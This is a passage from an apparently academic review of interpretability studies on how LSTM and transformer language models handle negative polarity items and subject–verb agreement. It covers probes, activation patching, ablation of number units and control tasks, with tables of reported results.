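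Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, tested how much conclusions about a model's knowledge of NPIs depend on the method used. BERT is a transformer that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. They generated 136,000 sentences covering nine kinds of licensing environment, and varied whether a licensor was present, whether an NPI was present, and whether the NPI was in scope. For example, "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery" is acceptable, but "Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery" is not, because "ever" is outside the scope of "whether".

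| Method | Requirement for success | Result for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability judgement | A trained classifier labels single sentences correctly | Perfect on environments used in training; when held out, over 0.9 for "not" but 0.58 for simple questions (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
| Gradient pairs | The classifier gives the acceptable sentence a higher score | Nearly perfect |
| Absolute pairs | The classifier labels both sentences correctly | Lower when the pair differs in licensor or scope |
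| Fill in the blank | BERT itself gives the acceptable word a higher probability | 76–93% when the word is the NPI; much more variable when it is the licensor |
| Probe | A classifier reads the feature from BERT's internal states | Near ceiling for the presence of a licensor; inconsistent for scope |

BERT appears to have mastered NPIs when tested only with gradient pairs, but the scope probe raises serious doubts. All the methods except the fill-in-the-blank test involve training a classifier on labelled examples, so some of the knowledge may come from that training rather than from BERT. Word vectors alone were enough to detect licensors almost perfectly, probably because licensors tend to occur near NPIs. Detecting scope requires at least some information about word order, which makes it the more informative test.

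The correct answers are also less certain than for agreement. Warstadt and colleagues asked English speakers to rate a sample of 500 sentences. The raters accepted 81.3% of the sentences labelled acceptable, but only 55% of those that had quantifiers such as "every". They also accepted some sentences with "any" that were labelled unacceptable, perhaps because "any" can also be used without a licensor, as in "Any cat hunts mice".

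### Linking a probe to the output weights

Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) returned to LSTMs and the question of meaning in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*. They trained new networks with the same design and Wikipedia text as the published network, and tested them on the nine environments from the BERT study. The probe used the hidden state just before the NPI to distinguish downward monotone (downward entailing) contexts, such as those with "rarely", from closely matched contexts that do not license NPIs, such as those with "sometimes". It was right 97% of the time.

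To find out whether the environments had anything in common, they trained the probe on eight of them and tested it on the ninth. They also checked whether the networks gave the NPI a higher probability in the licensing context. Finally, to deal with collocation, they removed every sentence from the training text in which one of a given environment's licensors came before an NPI, then trained three networks on what was left. They did this separately for each environment. The text without "not … any" still contained "not" and "any", but not in that combination.

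| Environment | Probe, trained on the other eight | NPI preference correct | NPI preference correct, combination removed from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| "only" | 94% | 84% | 74% |
| "rarely" and similar adverbs | 93% | 88% | 81% |
| "wonder whether" | 93% | 85% | 83% |
| "not" | 91% | 82% | 69% |
| "if" | 81% | 80% | 65% |
| Simple questions | 80% | 72% | 68% |
| "every" and similar quantifiers | 78% | 79% | 69% |
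| Superlatives | 66% | 76% | 72% |

Guessing would give 50%. The drops in the last column show that the original networks relied partly on collocation. But a network that was never trained on "any" after "not" and still prefers it there must be generalising from other licensors. This is good evidence that collocation alone doesn't explain the results.

The study also connects the probe to the network's predictions. Each word $w$ has its own row of 650 weights, $d_w$, in the output matrix $D$ that turns hidden states into word scores. The probe has 650 weights too, which form a vector $p$. Moving the hidden state a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $p$, towards "downward monotone", therefore changes the score of $w$ by

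$$\Delta z_w = \varepsilon \,(d_w \cdot p)$$

The closer $d_w$ and $p$ are in direction, the more this raises the word's score. Jumelet and colleagues ranked all 50,000 words by how similar the two directions were, and the median rank of 11 NPIs was 9. Whatever the probe detects, the output layer converts it into higher scores for NPIs. Even without an intervention, this is much better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe's accuracy is, because it follows from the weights that produce the predictions.

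The probe still scored 95% on networks trained on text from which every sentence containing any of 40 NPI expressions had been removed. These networks distinguished the two kinds of context without ever having seen an NPI, so the probe was not simply detecting that an NPI was likely to come next.

It is less clear that the distinction is based on monotonicity. The researchers counted all nine environments as downward monotone, although the definition does not obviously apply to questions, which are neither true nor false. In practice the label meant "licenses NPIs", so the probe might have picked up some other property that the licensors share. Simple questions also fitted badly, with a median NPI rank of 14,124 when the researchers trained a probe on that environment alone. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the networks learn the inferences or something that merely correlates with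 them.

### Separating the accounts in transformers

Current models rarely get English NPIs wrong. Güven and colleagues tested 12 multilingual models on 212 English minimal pairs made from natural sentences. The models averaged 98.5%, compared with 62.3% for a five-gram model. So the remaining questions about English are about how the models get NPIs right.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for a single mechanism behind eight NPI constructions in transformers of the Pythia and Gemma 3 families. They used activation patching, which runs a model on one sentence but replaces the activity of one component with its activity on a matching sentence, such as one with "The" in place of "No". If the probability of "any" changes, that component matters. Different components mattered for different constructions, with no shared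 pattern. The same method did find a shared mechanism for sentences with displaced words like "who", so it can detect one where it exists.

Kumon and Yanaka take this as evidence against a single mechanism based on monotonicity in such models. It contradicts the LSTM results less directly than it may seem, because the architectures differ and the two methods examine different things. The probe examined the final state just before the NPI, while patching traces how information reaches that state, and several routes could lead to a similar final state.

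Tang (2026), in *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, tested a case where the two theories predict different results. The Mandarin word *shenme* ("what") can also mean "something", but according to linguists only in non-veridical contexts. "Perhaps" should therefore license *shenme* but not "any", and it did so in all 11 models that passed a preliminary check. Possibility, necessity and evidential adverbs such as "perhaps", "surely" and "apparently" raised the probability of the Mandarin words by 0.42 to 2.33 times as much as negation did, while the figures for English "any" were between −0.26 and 0.15. The models therefore do not just apply one general rule about licensors to both languages.

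"Only" should show the reverse pattern. It raised the probability of "any", but much less than negation did, and just 3 of the 11 models met Tang's criterion for "only".

Tang also intervened on the models' internal states. The average difference between states in licensing and non-licensing English contexts defines a direction. Removing the part of each state along that direction reduced the effect of negation on "any" by 21% to 76%. In 8 of the 11 models, it also reduced the effect of "only" and similar contexts, which were not used to define the direction. This provides, for transformers, the kind of causal evidence that the 2018 study of LSTMs lacked. However, Tang's study has no ratings from independent native speakers. Also, a model that distinguishes "perhaps" from "only" has learned where "any" occurs, but it could do so without drawing the inferences that linguists use to explain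 the distinction.

### Searching for violation detectors

A model might also have internal states that respond specifically to broken rules. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) searched for such states in six transformers with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used the BLiMP minimal pairs, which cover 13 phenomena including agreement and NPIs. The models preferred the grammatical sentence in 74% to 80% of pairs.

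To break down the models' internal activity, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite it as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. They picked the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, set them to zero, and applied three criteria:

1. The ungrammatical sentences should become more probable.
2. The grammatical sentences should hardly change.
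3. The effect should favour the ungrammatical sentences over the grammatical ones.

Many phenomena met the first criterion, but few met the second. In GPT-2, for example, removing the chosen features raised the log probability of ungrammatical NPI sentences by 0.25, but it also raised the log probability of grammatical ones by 0.17, well over the permitted 0.05. The features therefore seem to affect sentences more generally. Only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2, met all three criteria with statistical significance.

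The third criterion is a poor measure of selectivity. Hardy and Padó calculate the score as the log probability of the ungrammatical sentence minus that of the grammatical one after the ablation, so it depends heavily on which sentence the model gave a higher probability beforehand. GPT-2's NPI score of 3.90 counts as a pass, but removing random features instead gave a score of 3.82. The chosen features therefore contributed only about 0.08, and the rest reflects the same problem with whole-sentence probabilities that affected Marvin and Linzen's test. For reflexive pronouns and similar cases, where GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentences clearly higher probabilities, the ablation would have had to reverse that order to produce a passing score.

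Hardy and Padó suggest that their score may have picked the wrong features, that the autoencoders may have failed to isolate the right ones, or that the information may be spread over several layers. There may also be no violation detectors to find. In the LSTMs from 2021, a licensing context moves the hidden state in a direction that raises the scores of NPIs. Without a licensor, as in "Mary has eaten any cookies", the score of "any" isn't raised and its probability stays low. A network that works this way represents what permits an NPI and doesn't need an internal state that represents the error.

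## Reading grammatical number from hidden states, and changing it

Jumelet and Hupkes could read the scope of a negation from the network's hidden states, but they did not find out whether the network used that information. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) investigated this question for subject–verb agreement in *Under the Hood*. They trained probes to predict grammatical number from the internal states of the English network that Gulordava and colleagues had published, then used the probes to change those states partway through a sentence.

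### Probes at every word

They took 1,000 sentences from a parsed corpus of about 1.5 million, choosing ones with five words between the subject and the verb. As the network read these sentences, they recorded the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates of both layers at every word. They labelled each recording "singular" or "plural" according to the main verb, and trained a separate probe for each of the ten kinds of recording. Every word in a sentence has the same label, so a probe scores well only if it can also read the number at words like "in", which have no number of their own.

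For testing, they separated the sentences on which the network preferred the correct verb from those on which it preferred the wrong one. The probes' average accuracies over all words were as follows, where guessing would give 50%:

| Probe reads | Lower layer, verb right | Lower layer, verb wrong | Upper layer, verb right | Upper layer, verb wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
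| Cell state | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
| Forget gate | 69% | 55% | 86% | 61% |
| Input gate | 68% | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| Output gate | 69% | 56% | 87% | 60% |

Number is easier to read in the upper layer, and much easier when the network then chooses the right verb. The same probes read both groups of sentences, so the probes' power can't explain the gap between 90% and 62%. We would expect such a gap if the choice of verb depended on the states that the probes read. But some sentences might also have features that separately cause errors in the probe's reading and in the choice of verb.

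### How the code for number changes

The probes did best at or just after the subject and the verb, and worse in between. Yet the network often chose the right verb, so it must have kept the number somehow. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that the way the network stored the number changed during the sentence. They took sentences with an attractor three words after the subject and the verb six words after the subject. They trained a separate probe for each position and tested every probe on every position, using the upper layer's cell state.

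When the network chose the right verb, the probes trained at the subject and at the verb did poorly at other words. Probes trained on the words in between worked well at each other's positions, with accuracy dropping only slightly at the attractor. The network therefore seems to encode number one way just after reading the subject, and then in another, more stable way until it reaches the verb.

A probe trained after the attractor could have learned to give the opposite of the most recent noun's number, because an attractor always has the opposite number to the subject and every training sentence had one in the same place. That rule would fail at the two words before the attractor, where the most recent noun is normally the subject. The probe trained just after the attractor had the highest accuracy across positions, which is good evidence that it had not learned the rule.

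When the network chose the wrong verb, the probes were less accurate even at the subject and the next word, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below 50%. A probe with no information would score about 50%, so if the accuracy is reliably lower, the states still carry information about number but indicate the wrong one. Giulianelli and colleagues instead say that the states no longer contain any information about number at that point.

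The weakness at the subject is more surprising, because it means that the attractor is not the only source of the error. Some subjects may give the network too little information about their number. For example, a noun outside its vocabulary appears only as the symbol for unknown words, and "series" has the same form in the singular and the plural.

### Moving the state along the probe's direction

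Since the trouble often started at the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened there. A linear probe for number has a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and calculates the probability of "plural" as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Let $y$ be 1 if the correct label is "plural" and 0 if it is "singular". The probe's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct label, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the hidden state is $(p-y)w$. Taking a step against the gradient gives the new state

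$$h' = h - \eta\,(p - y)\,w$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. They used $\eta = 0.5$.

Suppose that the hidden state has just two numbers, $h = (0.50, -0.40)$, and that $w = (1, 2)$ and $b = 0$. Then $w \cdot h = -0.30$ and $p = 0.43$, so the probe leans slightly towards "singular". If the subject is in fact plural, $p - y = -0.57$, and the intervention adds about $0.29w$ to the state. The label determines which way the state moves:

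| | Hidden state | Probe's probability of "plural" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | (0.50, −0.40) | 0.43 |
| With the label "plural" | (0.79, 0.17) | 0.76 |
| With the label "singular" | (0.29, −0.83) | 0.20 |

The step shrinks as the probe's prediction gets closer to the label. If the probe had assigned "plural" a probability of 0.95, the intervention would have added only $0.025w$.

Giulianelli and colleagues changed the hidden and cell states of both layers once, right after the subject, then let the network process the rest of the sentence. The probes became more accurate at later words too, and in some cases the improvement grew as the sentence went on. Number also became easier to read from the gates, which the researchers had not changed directly.

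On the agreement test that Gulordava and colleagues built, accuracy rose in both conditions:

| Sentences | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The test has 41 original sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so these percentages mean that the network got 35 originals right instead of 32, and 279 nonsense sentences instead of 261. The paper emphasises the result on the originals, but that is a gain of only three sentences. The gain of 18 nonsense sentences is better evidence, although the nonsense sentences are all variants of the same 41 originals. Six of the nine errors on the originals and 90 of the 108 on the nonsense sentences remained. In those cases the step may have been too small, or the network may have lost the grammatical number later in the sentence.

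One example is "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". Before the intervention, the network slightly preferred "suggest". Afterwards, "suggests" was about twice as probable as "suggest", mainly because "suggest" had become less probable. The probabilities of "in" and "2003" hardly changed.

The intervention shows that moving the state along $w$ affects the verb, but not that the network became better at agreement, because the researchers supplied the correct label, which is enough to choose the verb without a network. Replacing the label with the probe's own prediction would not help either, since that would only push each state further toward the number the probe already assigns to it.

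The evidence would have been stronger if the paper had also reported the results of pushing the state towards the wrong number, which should lower accuracy, and of pushing it equally far in a random direction, which should have very little effect.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a more demanding experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. They found directions in its internal states that corresponded to the owner of each square. When they shifted a state to change a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board. This test is more specific because changing different squares should lead to different sets of legal moves.

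### Objections to probing

A high probe score might reflect what the probe learned from its labels rather than what the network learned in training. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this by also probing an untrained LSTM with random weights. Their classifiers, which had 1,000 hidden units, predicted each word's part of speech (45 possible tags) and a more detailed tag describing how the word combines with its neighbours (1,327 possible tags). The labelled data contained about 50,000 sentences.

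When the classifiers were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM was only 3 and 8 percentage points behind the best trained network on the two tasks. With 1% of the data, it did worse than every trained network and worse than giving each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a random network still passes on the identities of nearby words, so a classifier with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To check this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word, and the untrained LSTM did better than any of the trained ones.

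Giulianelli and colleagues trained their main probes on 1,000 sentences, which is much closer to the condition in which the untrained network failed. An untrained network would still have been a useful comparison, especially at the subject, where the probe only needs to recognise the word that the network has just read.

The scrambled-label check in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) addresses the same problem. They call the version with arbitrary labels a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates a control task for parts of speech, in which the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, then relabels the whole text with those tags. If "walk" gets the tag "adjective", it is labelled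 an adjective wherever it occurs. A probe that learns these arbitrary tags well could have memorised the real ones too. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy on parts of speech, which supports using simple probes, as Giulianelli and colleagues did.

However, selectivity depends on disputed assumptions about the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on the control task and 19.80 points more on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The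 researchers questioned the assumption that the network contributes nothing when the labels are random. If a hidden state clearly identifies the current word, it contains what a probe needs to look up that word's arbitrary tag.

The control also has to suit the property being probed. Subject number is a property of the sentence, and a word like "in" occurs in both singular and plural sentences, so giving each word a fixed random tag would be a poor control. A better one would give each noun an arbitrary label and apply the subject's label to every word in its sentence. If a probe could recover those labels several words after the subject as easily as it recovers number, the network might be storing which noun was the subject.

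Researchers still adapt control tasks in this way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will restore a correct answer when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe might learn only each state's position. To check this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. On a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

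A probe may also learn a feature that only correlates with the intended property. Yetman discusses work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true from false statements using the internal states of a LLaMA model. The probes were between 72.2% and 97.3% accurate, but their accuracy dropped sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. They had probably learned a feature that happened to match truth in the training sets.

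Even a probe that detects exactly the right property may be detecting information that the network does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions leftovers from earlier processing as an example, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the gap between information and use as a general problem for probing. A subject's number also helps a language model predict whether "it" or "they" will follow. If the network used number only for pronouns and predicted verbs from other information, a probe for number would score just as well. The intervention on the verb addresses this objection, which a better probe could not do.

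### Removing the information

Another way to test for use is to delete the information and see what gets worse, as Elazar and colleagues did. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains the method. The researcher trains a linear probe and removes the part of each state that lies along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

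In the two-number example, this turns $(0.50, -0.40)$ into $(0.56, -0.28)$. Now $w \cdot h' = 0$, so this probe gives both labels a probability of 0.5. In a state with hundreds of numbers, another linear probe may still detect the property in a different direction. The researcher therefore trains a new probe on the changed states and repeats the process until linear probes can no longer detect the property.

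Any deletion might damage a network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Harding points out two remaining problems. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property, so the network might be able to recover it too. The deletion can also remove other information that shares the same directions, such as a word's part of speech, and then we can't tell which loss made the predictions worse.

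For this reason, Harding requires the output to get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If deleting number brings both to about 50%, this supports the claim that the model used number. If the model switches to "was" instead, the deletion has probably affected tense. The expected change is slightly different for the LSTM, because it defaults to the singular. Deleting number might cause errors only in plural sentences, so overall accuracy could hide much of the effect.

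### Activating an unused pathway

An intervention can also mislead by making the network do something it never does on its own. Suppose that the second value in a hidden state affects the verb only when it exceeds 1, and that in ordinary text it never exceeds 0.8. Raising it to 1.5 would change the verb, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network normally chooses verbs this way. Harding raises the related concern that a state far outside its usual range may cause strange behaviour that gets worse with every later step.

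Researchers usually respond by keeping the change small and comparing the altered network with the original. Giulianelli and colleagues found no strong difference in perplexity on a small set of sentences. Their earlier results also help, since the unaltered network made errors on sentences where its number signal was weak at the subject. An unused pathway would not explain that pattern, although a common cause, such as an unfamiliar noun, might explain both the weak signal and the errors.

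A more direct safeguard is to use a state that the network has produced. The experimenter could run the network on "The boy near the cars" and "The boys near the cars", then replace the state after "boy" in the first sentence with the state after "boys" from the second. Harding notes that this assumes the copied state encodes the right number and matches the original in everything else. These assumptions are reasonable for such a simple pair, but less so for sentences that the network gets wrong.

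Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a part of the network that normally helps produce the right verb. If another part can also produce that verb, changing the first may have no effect. Yetman compares this to a house hit by lightning during a kitchen fire, when either alone would have burned it down. This is a particular problem when researchers ablate one unit at a time.

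### Conditions for representing number

Millière's three conditions for representation come largely from Harding, who also turns each of them into an experiment: a probe for information, a removal for use, and a correction for misrepresentation. Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, without claiming that all of them are necessary. The results on number bear on both proposals:

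| Condition | Proposed by | Evidence for number in the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the state carries information about the feature | Both | The upper layer's probe is right 90% of the time when the verb is right |
| Use: the system uses that information for the task | Harding | No removal experiment, but changing the state changes the verb |
| Misrepresentation: the state can be wrong about the feature | Harding | Correcting states at the subject repairs some errors |
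| Exploitability: the system can adjust its behaviour to the information | Yetman | A linear probe can read it, and the verb responds to it |
| Behaviour: doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature | Yetman | Partial, with 78% of original and 71% of nonsense sentences right |
| Role: the state is one of the causes in the mechanism | Yetman | The intervention affects later states and the verb |

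Harding classifies the intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues as an approximate correction. It is approximate because it relies on a single probe for each state and could also change other properties. The same formula could provide the missing removal experiment if $y$ were set to 0.5, which would move each state towards the point where the probe gives singular and plural equal probability.

Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because a system's success also depends on how it uses a representation. Someone who always reads a good map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while a map that is right only about the highways is good enough for a driver who never leaves them. This is a fair point about representation in general, but misrepresentation is useful for agreement because it supports a specific explanation of the network's errors. If the network picks "suggest" because it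 has recorded the subject as plural, changing that record should change the verb, and in some sentences it did.

A state can meet either set of conditions for representing a noun's number, whether the network selected that noun because it was the subject or because it came first. In most of the sentences that Giulianelli and colleagues used, the subject is probably also the first noun. Harding accepts that when researchers cannot separate two correlated properties, it may be indeterminate which one a state represents. Here they could separate them with sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles". If the state before "smiles" indicates a singular, and pushing it towards the plural makes "smile" more likely, the state is at least not just a record of the first noun's number.

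### A right answer inside a wrong one

When the LSTM chose the wrong verb, its internal states often encoded number poorly. By contrast, *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes transformers that give wrong answers even though a probe can read the right ones from their internal states. Venkatesh gave five small Llama and Qwen models a list with the word "apple" repeated ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how many times it appeared. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

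Venkatesh then trained linear probes to predict the count from the state at the prompt's last token, using 13 lists with 3 to 15 repetitions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the count at every layer above the word embeddings. They accounted for at least 95% in all three failing models at the layers where the wrong answer took over.

To find out where the wrong answer came from, Venkatesh applied each model's output layer to its intermediate states, which shows what number the model would favour if processing stopped there. In each model that failed, the wrong number became fixed at a block of units between 85% and 93% of the way through the network. He concludes that the models represent the count correctly and that this block then overwrites it. He mentions that Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern when models count letters.

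The evidence for a correct count is weaker than the probe scores suggest. In the probe's lists, the number of repetitions always equalled the length of the list, so the probe could have been reading the length of the prompt. Testing the probe on lists of the same length with different numbers of apples and bananas would distinguish a count of repetitions from prompt length. Venkatesh tests the models' answers on a list of nine apples and one banana, but does not report the probe's prediction for it.

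The intermediate answers also complicate the claim that the block overwrites a correct count. In Llama-3.2-1B, the favoured number just before the block was 12 for every list length he tested from 8 to 15. For ten apples, the block therefore replaced one wrong answer with another, at least in the form the output layer reads. Switching the block off did not produce the right count at any length tested.

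The case is stronger for Llama-3.2-3B. For ten apples, the model favoured 10 just before the last block in question, and the block changed this to 14. However, the model also favoured 10 at that point for lists of 11 and 12. When Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average over lists of unrelated words, the model answered 11, 11 and 13 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples. With commas or line breaks instead of spaces, it answered correctly for ten apples. So this model can count ten items, and its late block contributes to the error when only spaces separate them.

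If the probe is reading the count, these failures need a different repair from the LSTM's. Moving a state towards the right number can help when the state is wrong, but does little when the state is already right and a later computation overrides it. Harding's account ties representation to a task, so it implies that the model does not represent the count when answering questions about space-separated lists, because it does not use the count there. Yetman's account covers behaviour across a wider range of tasks, so the same state could qualify as a representation if it produced the correct answers for comma-separated lists. Researchers could test this by moving the state along the probe's direction in both formats. If the answer changed with commas but not with spaces, that would be good evidence that the model has a usable count that does not reach the output when the list uses spaces.

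## The units that carry number to the verb

Giulianelli and colleagues trained each probe on all 650 units of a layer together, so the probes' accuracy does not show which units hold the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues ablated each of the 1,300 units in the same published network, one at a time, and measured how often the network still assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the incorrect one.

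### Two units out of 1,300

The test uses sentences generated from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The simplest template produces sentences like "the boy greets the guy". Other templates put adverbs, a name or a second noun between the subject and the verb.

Two units stood out. The table gives the accuracy of the intact network and of the network without each unit, with a dash where the loss was under ten percentage points:

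| Words before the verb | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100% | – | – |
| the boys | 100% | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
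| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |

Ablating unit 776 consistently reduces accuracy to around chance only when the subject is plural and the second noun is singular. Ablating unit 988 does so only when the subject is singular and the second noun is plural. No other single ablation consistently had this effect when the two nouns differed in number, so Lakretz and colleagues call these the plural unit and the singular unit. Both are in the upper layer, whose hidden state directly determines the word scores.

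The paper also tested the units on the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected. Removing the plural unit, 776, lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. If about a third of the subjects in this test are plural, as in the original collection, losing unit 776 causes errors on more than half of the plural ones. The plural unit therefore matters in ordinary text as well as in sentences designed to be difficult.

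These results suggest that the network stores both numbers but defaults to the singular when it has stored neither. If "singular" were only the absence of a plural signal, the network would not need a singular unit, yet without unit 988 it gets "the boy near the cars" right only 54.2% of the time. A singular default would explain why losing the plural unit lowers accuracy on "the boys near the cars" to 78.3%, although both nouns are plural, while losing the singular unit hardly affects "the boy near the car".

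Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the network may instead fall back on the plural, because plural verb forms are more frequent. This would explain why the intact network does worse on "the boy near the cars" than on "the boys near the car". But contextual decomposition of the same network showed a singular default, which counts against this. More likely, a plural signal from "cars" interferes with the choice of verb.

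### From the subject to the verb

The two units work much like the invented unit in the headline example. In "The boy near the cars", the singular unit stores its value at "boy", keeps it unchanged through "cars", and outputs it just before the verb. The plural unit does the same for "The boys near the car".

The invented unit stored singular and plural in one cell, with opposite signs. In the trained network, each unit opens its input gate mainly for its own number, and both units use negative values. The singular unit's weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so multiplying them by its negative value raises the scores of those forms. As an invented example, suppose its hidden state is −0.7 and its weights are −1.5 for "greets" and 1.5 for "greet". It then adds 1.05 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 1.05 from that of "greet", which makes "greets" about eight times as probable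 relative to "greet" as before. When Lakretz and colleagues plotted the real weights from these units to all the verbs in their tests, the singular and plural forms separated cleanly, which did not happen for two arbitrarily chosen units.

The real units also differ from the ideal in that their input gate is only nearly closed at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the car doors", the number comes from "doors", so a unit that shut its gate completely after "car" would store the wrong number. The delay does little harm, because the word after a simple noun is rarely another noun.

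The two units also inhibit each other. The weights between them are positive, and the active unit has a negative value, so it pushes the other unit's input and forget gates towards 0. A plural subject therefore helps keep the singular unit empty, which gives the output layer a clearer signal.

### A unit that controls the gates

For this to work, the gates must respond differently to "boy" and "cars". Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units track the sentence's structure and control the gates. To find these units, they used syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are".

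Words later in a sentence tend to have greater syntactic depth, so a unit that only counted words could be mistaken for one that tracks structure. The researchers therefore selected 4,033 words from 1,303 generated sentences so that every combination of position (7 to 12) and depth (3 to 8) was equally common. A regression on the hidden states of all the units explained 85% of the variation in depth. A small group of units had unusually large weights in the regression, and these became the candidate syntax units.

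Among them, unit 1150 had by far the clearest pattern. Its cell value rises between the subject and the main verb, then drops sharply. This happens even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, so the drop depends on reaching the main verb, not just any verb. The unit behaves like a marker that a subject still lacks its verb. This marker carries more information about structure than a word count would, but it is not a full record of the sentence's phrases.

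Its connections fit this role. Compared with the other incoming weights, those from unit 1150 to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are extremely positive (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean), and those to their input gates are extremely negative (16.2 and 7.2 below). Suppose that the weights are 6 and −6 and that nothing else affects the gates:

| | Hidden state of unit 1150 | Forget gate of number unit | Input gate of number unit |
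|---|---|---|---|
| Between subject and verb | 0.7 | σ(4.2) = 0.985 | σ(−4.2) = 0.015 |
| After the verb | −0.3 | σ(−1.8) = 0.14 | σ(1.8) = 0.86 |

While unit 1150 is positive, the number unit keeps 98.5% of its content at each word and takes in almost no new input. When unit 1150 turns negative, the number unit discards most of its content and can store a new number.

These weights help set the gates, so they are good evidence that unit 1150 influences the gates. How much the gates depend on that unit is less certain. In the unit-by-unit ablation, removing unit 1150 did not have the consistent effect that removing unit 776 or 988 did. Compared with removing random groups of the same size, removing all the syntax units together significantly lowered accuracy in four of five tests with an interfering noun, and the effect narrowly missed significance in the fifth. Other units probably help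 keep the gate values steady.

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial rules of thumb cannot entirely explain the network's success with agreement. In all their templates, however, the subject is also the first noun. The mechanism suggests that in "The bankers knew the officer smiles", unit 1150 should drop after "knew", the gates should open, and the number units should replace the plural of "bankers" with the singular of "officer". Recording the three units on such sentences would test this.

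### Units that follow the last noun

Ablating any single unit did little harm to agreement in short sentences such as "the boy probably greets the guy", so something other than units 776 and 988 must also supply the number there. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict the subject's number from the network's cell values at the subject, leaving out those two units. They then applied the decoder to later words in sentences such as "the boy near the cars".

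The decoder's score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means that the decoder gets the order exactly backwards. The decoder that used the rest of the network scored fairly high until just before the second noun, then fell to about 0. This means that at "cars", the rest of the network clearly encodes the number of "cars" rather than the first noun. Decoders that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 remained accurate throughout.

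The researchers identified ten of these short-range units in the upper layer. Like the long-range pair, they have opposite effects on singular and plural verb forms, but each switches when a noun of the other number appears. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on short sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten.

The network therefore has two ways of supplying number to the verb. The short-range units match the verb to the last noun, which works when that noun is the subject. The long-range units match it to a noun whose number the gates have protected. In "the boy near the cars", the short-range units favor a plural verb, while the long-range units favor a singular one. Adding an adverb after the second noun raised the intact network's accuracy from 87.2% to 91.2% with a singular subject and from 92.0% to 99.2% with a plural one, as we would expect if the influence of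 the last noun fades within a word or so.

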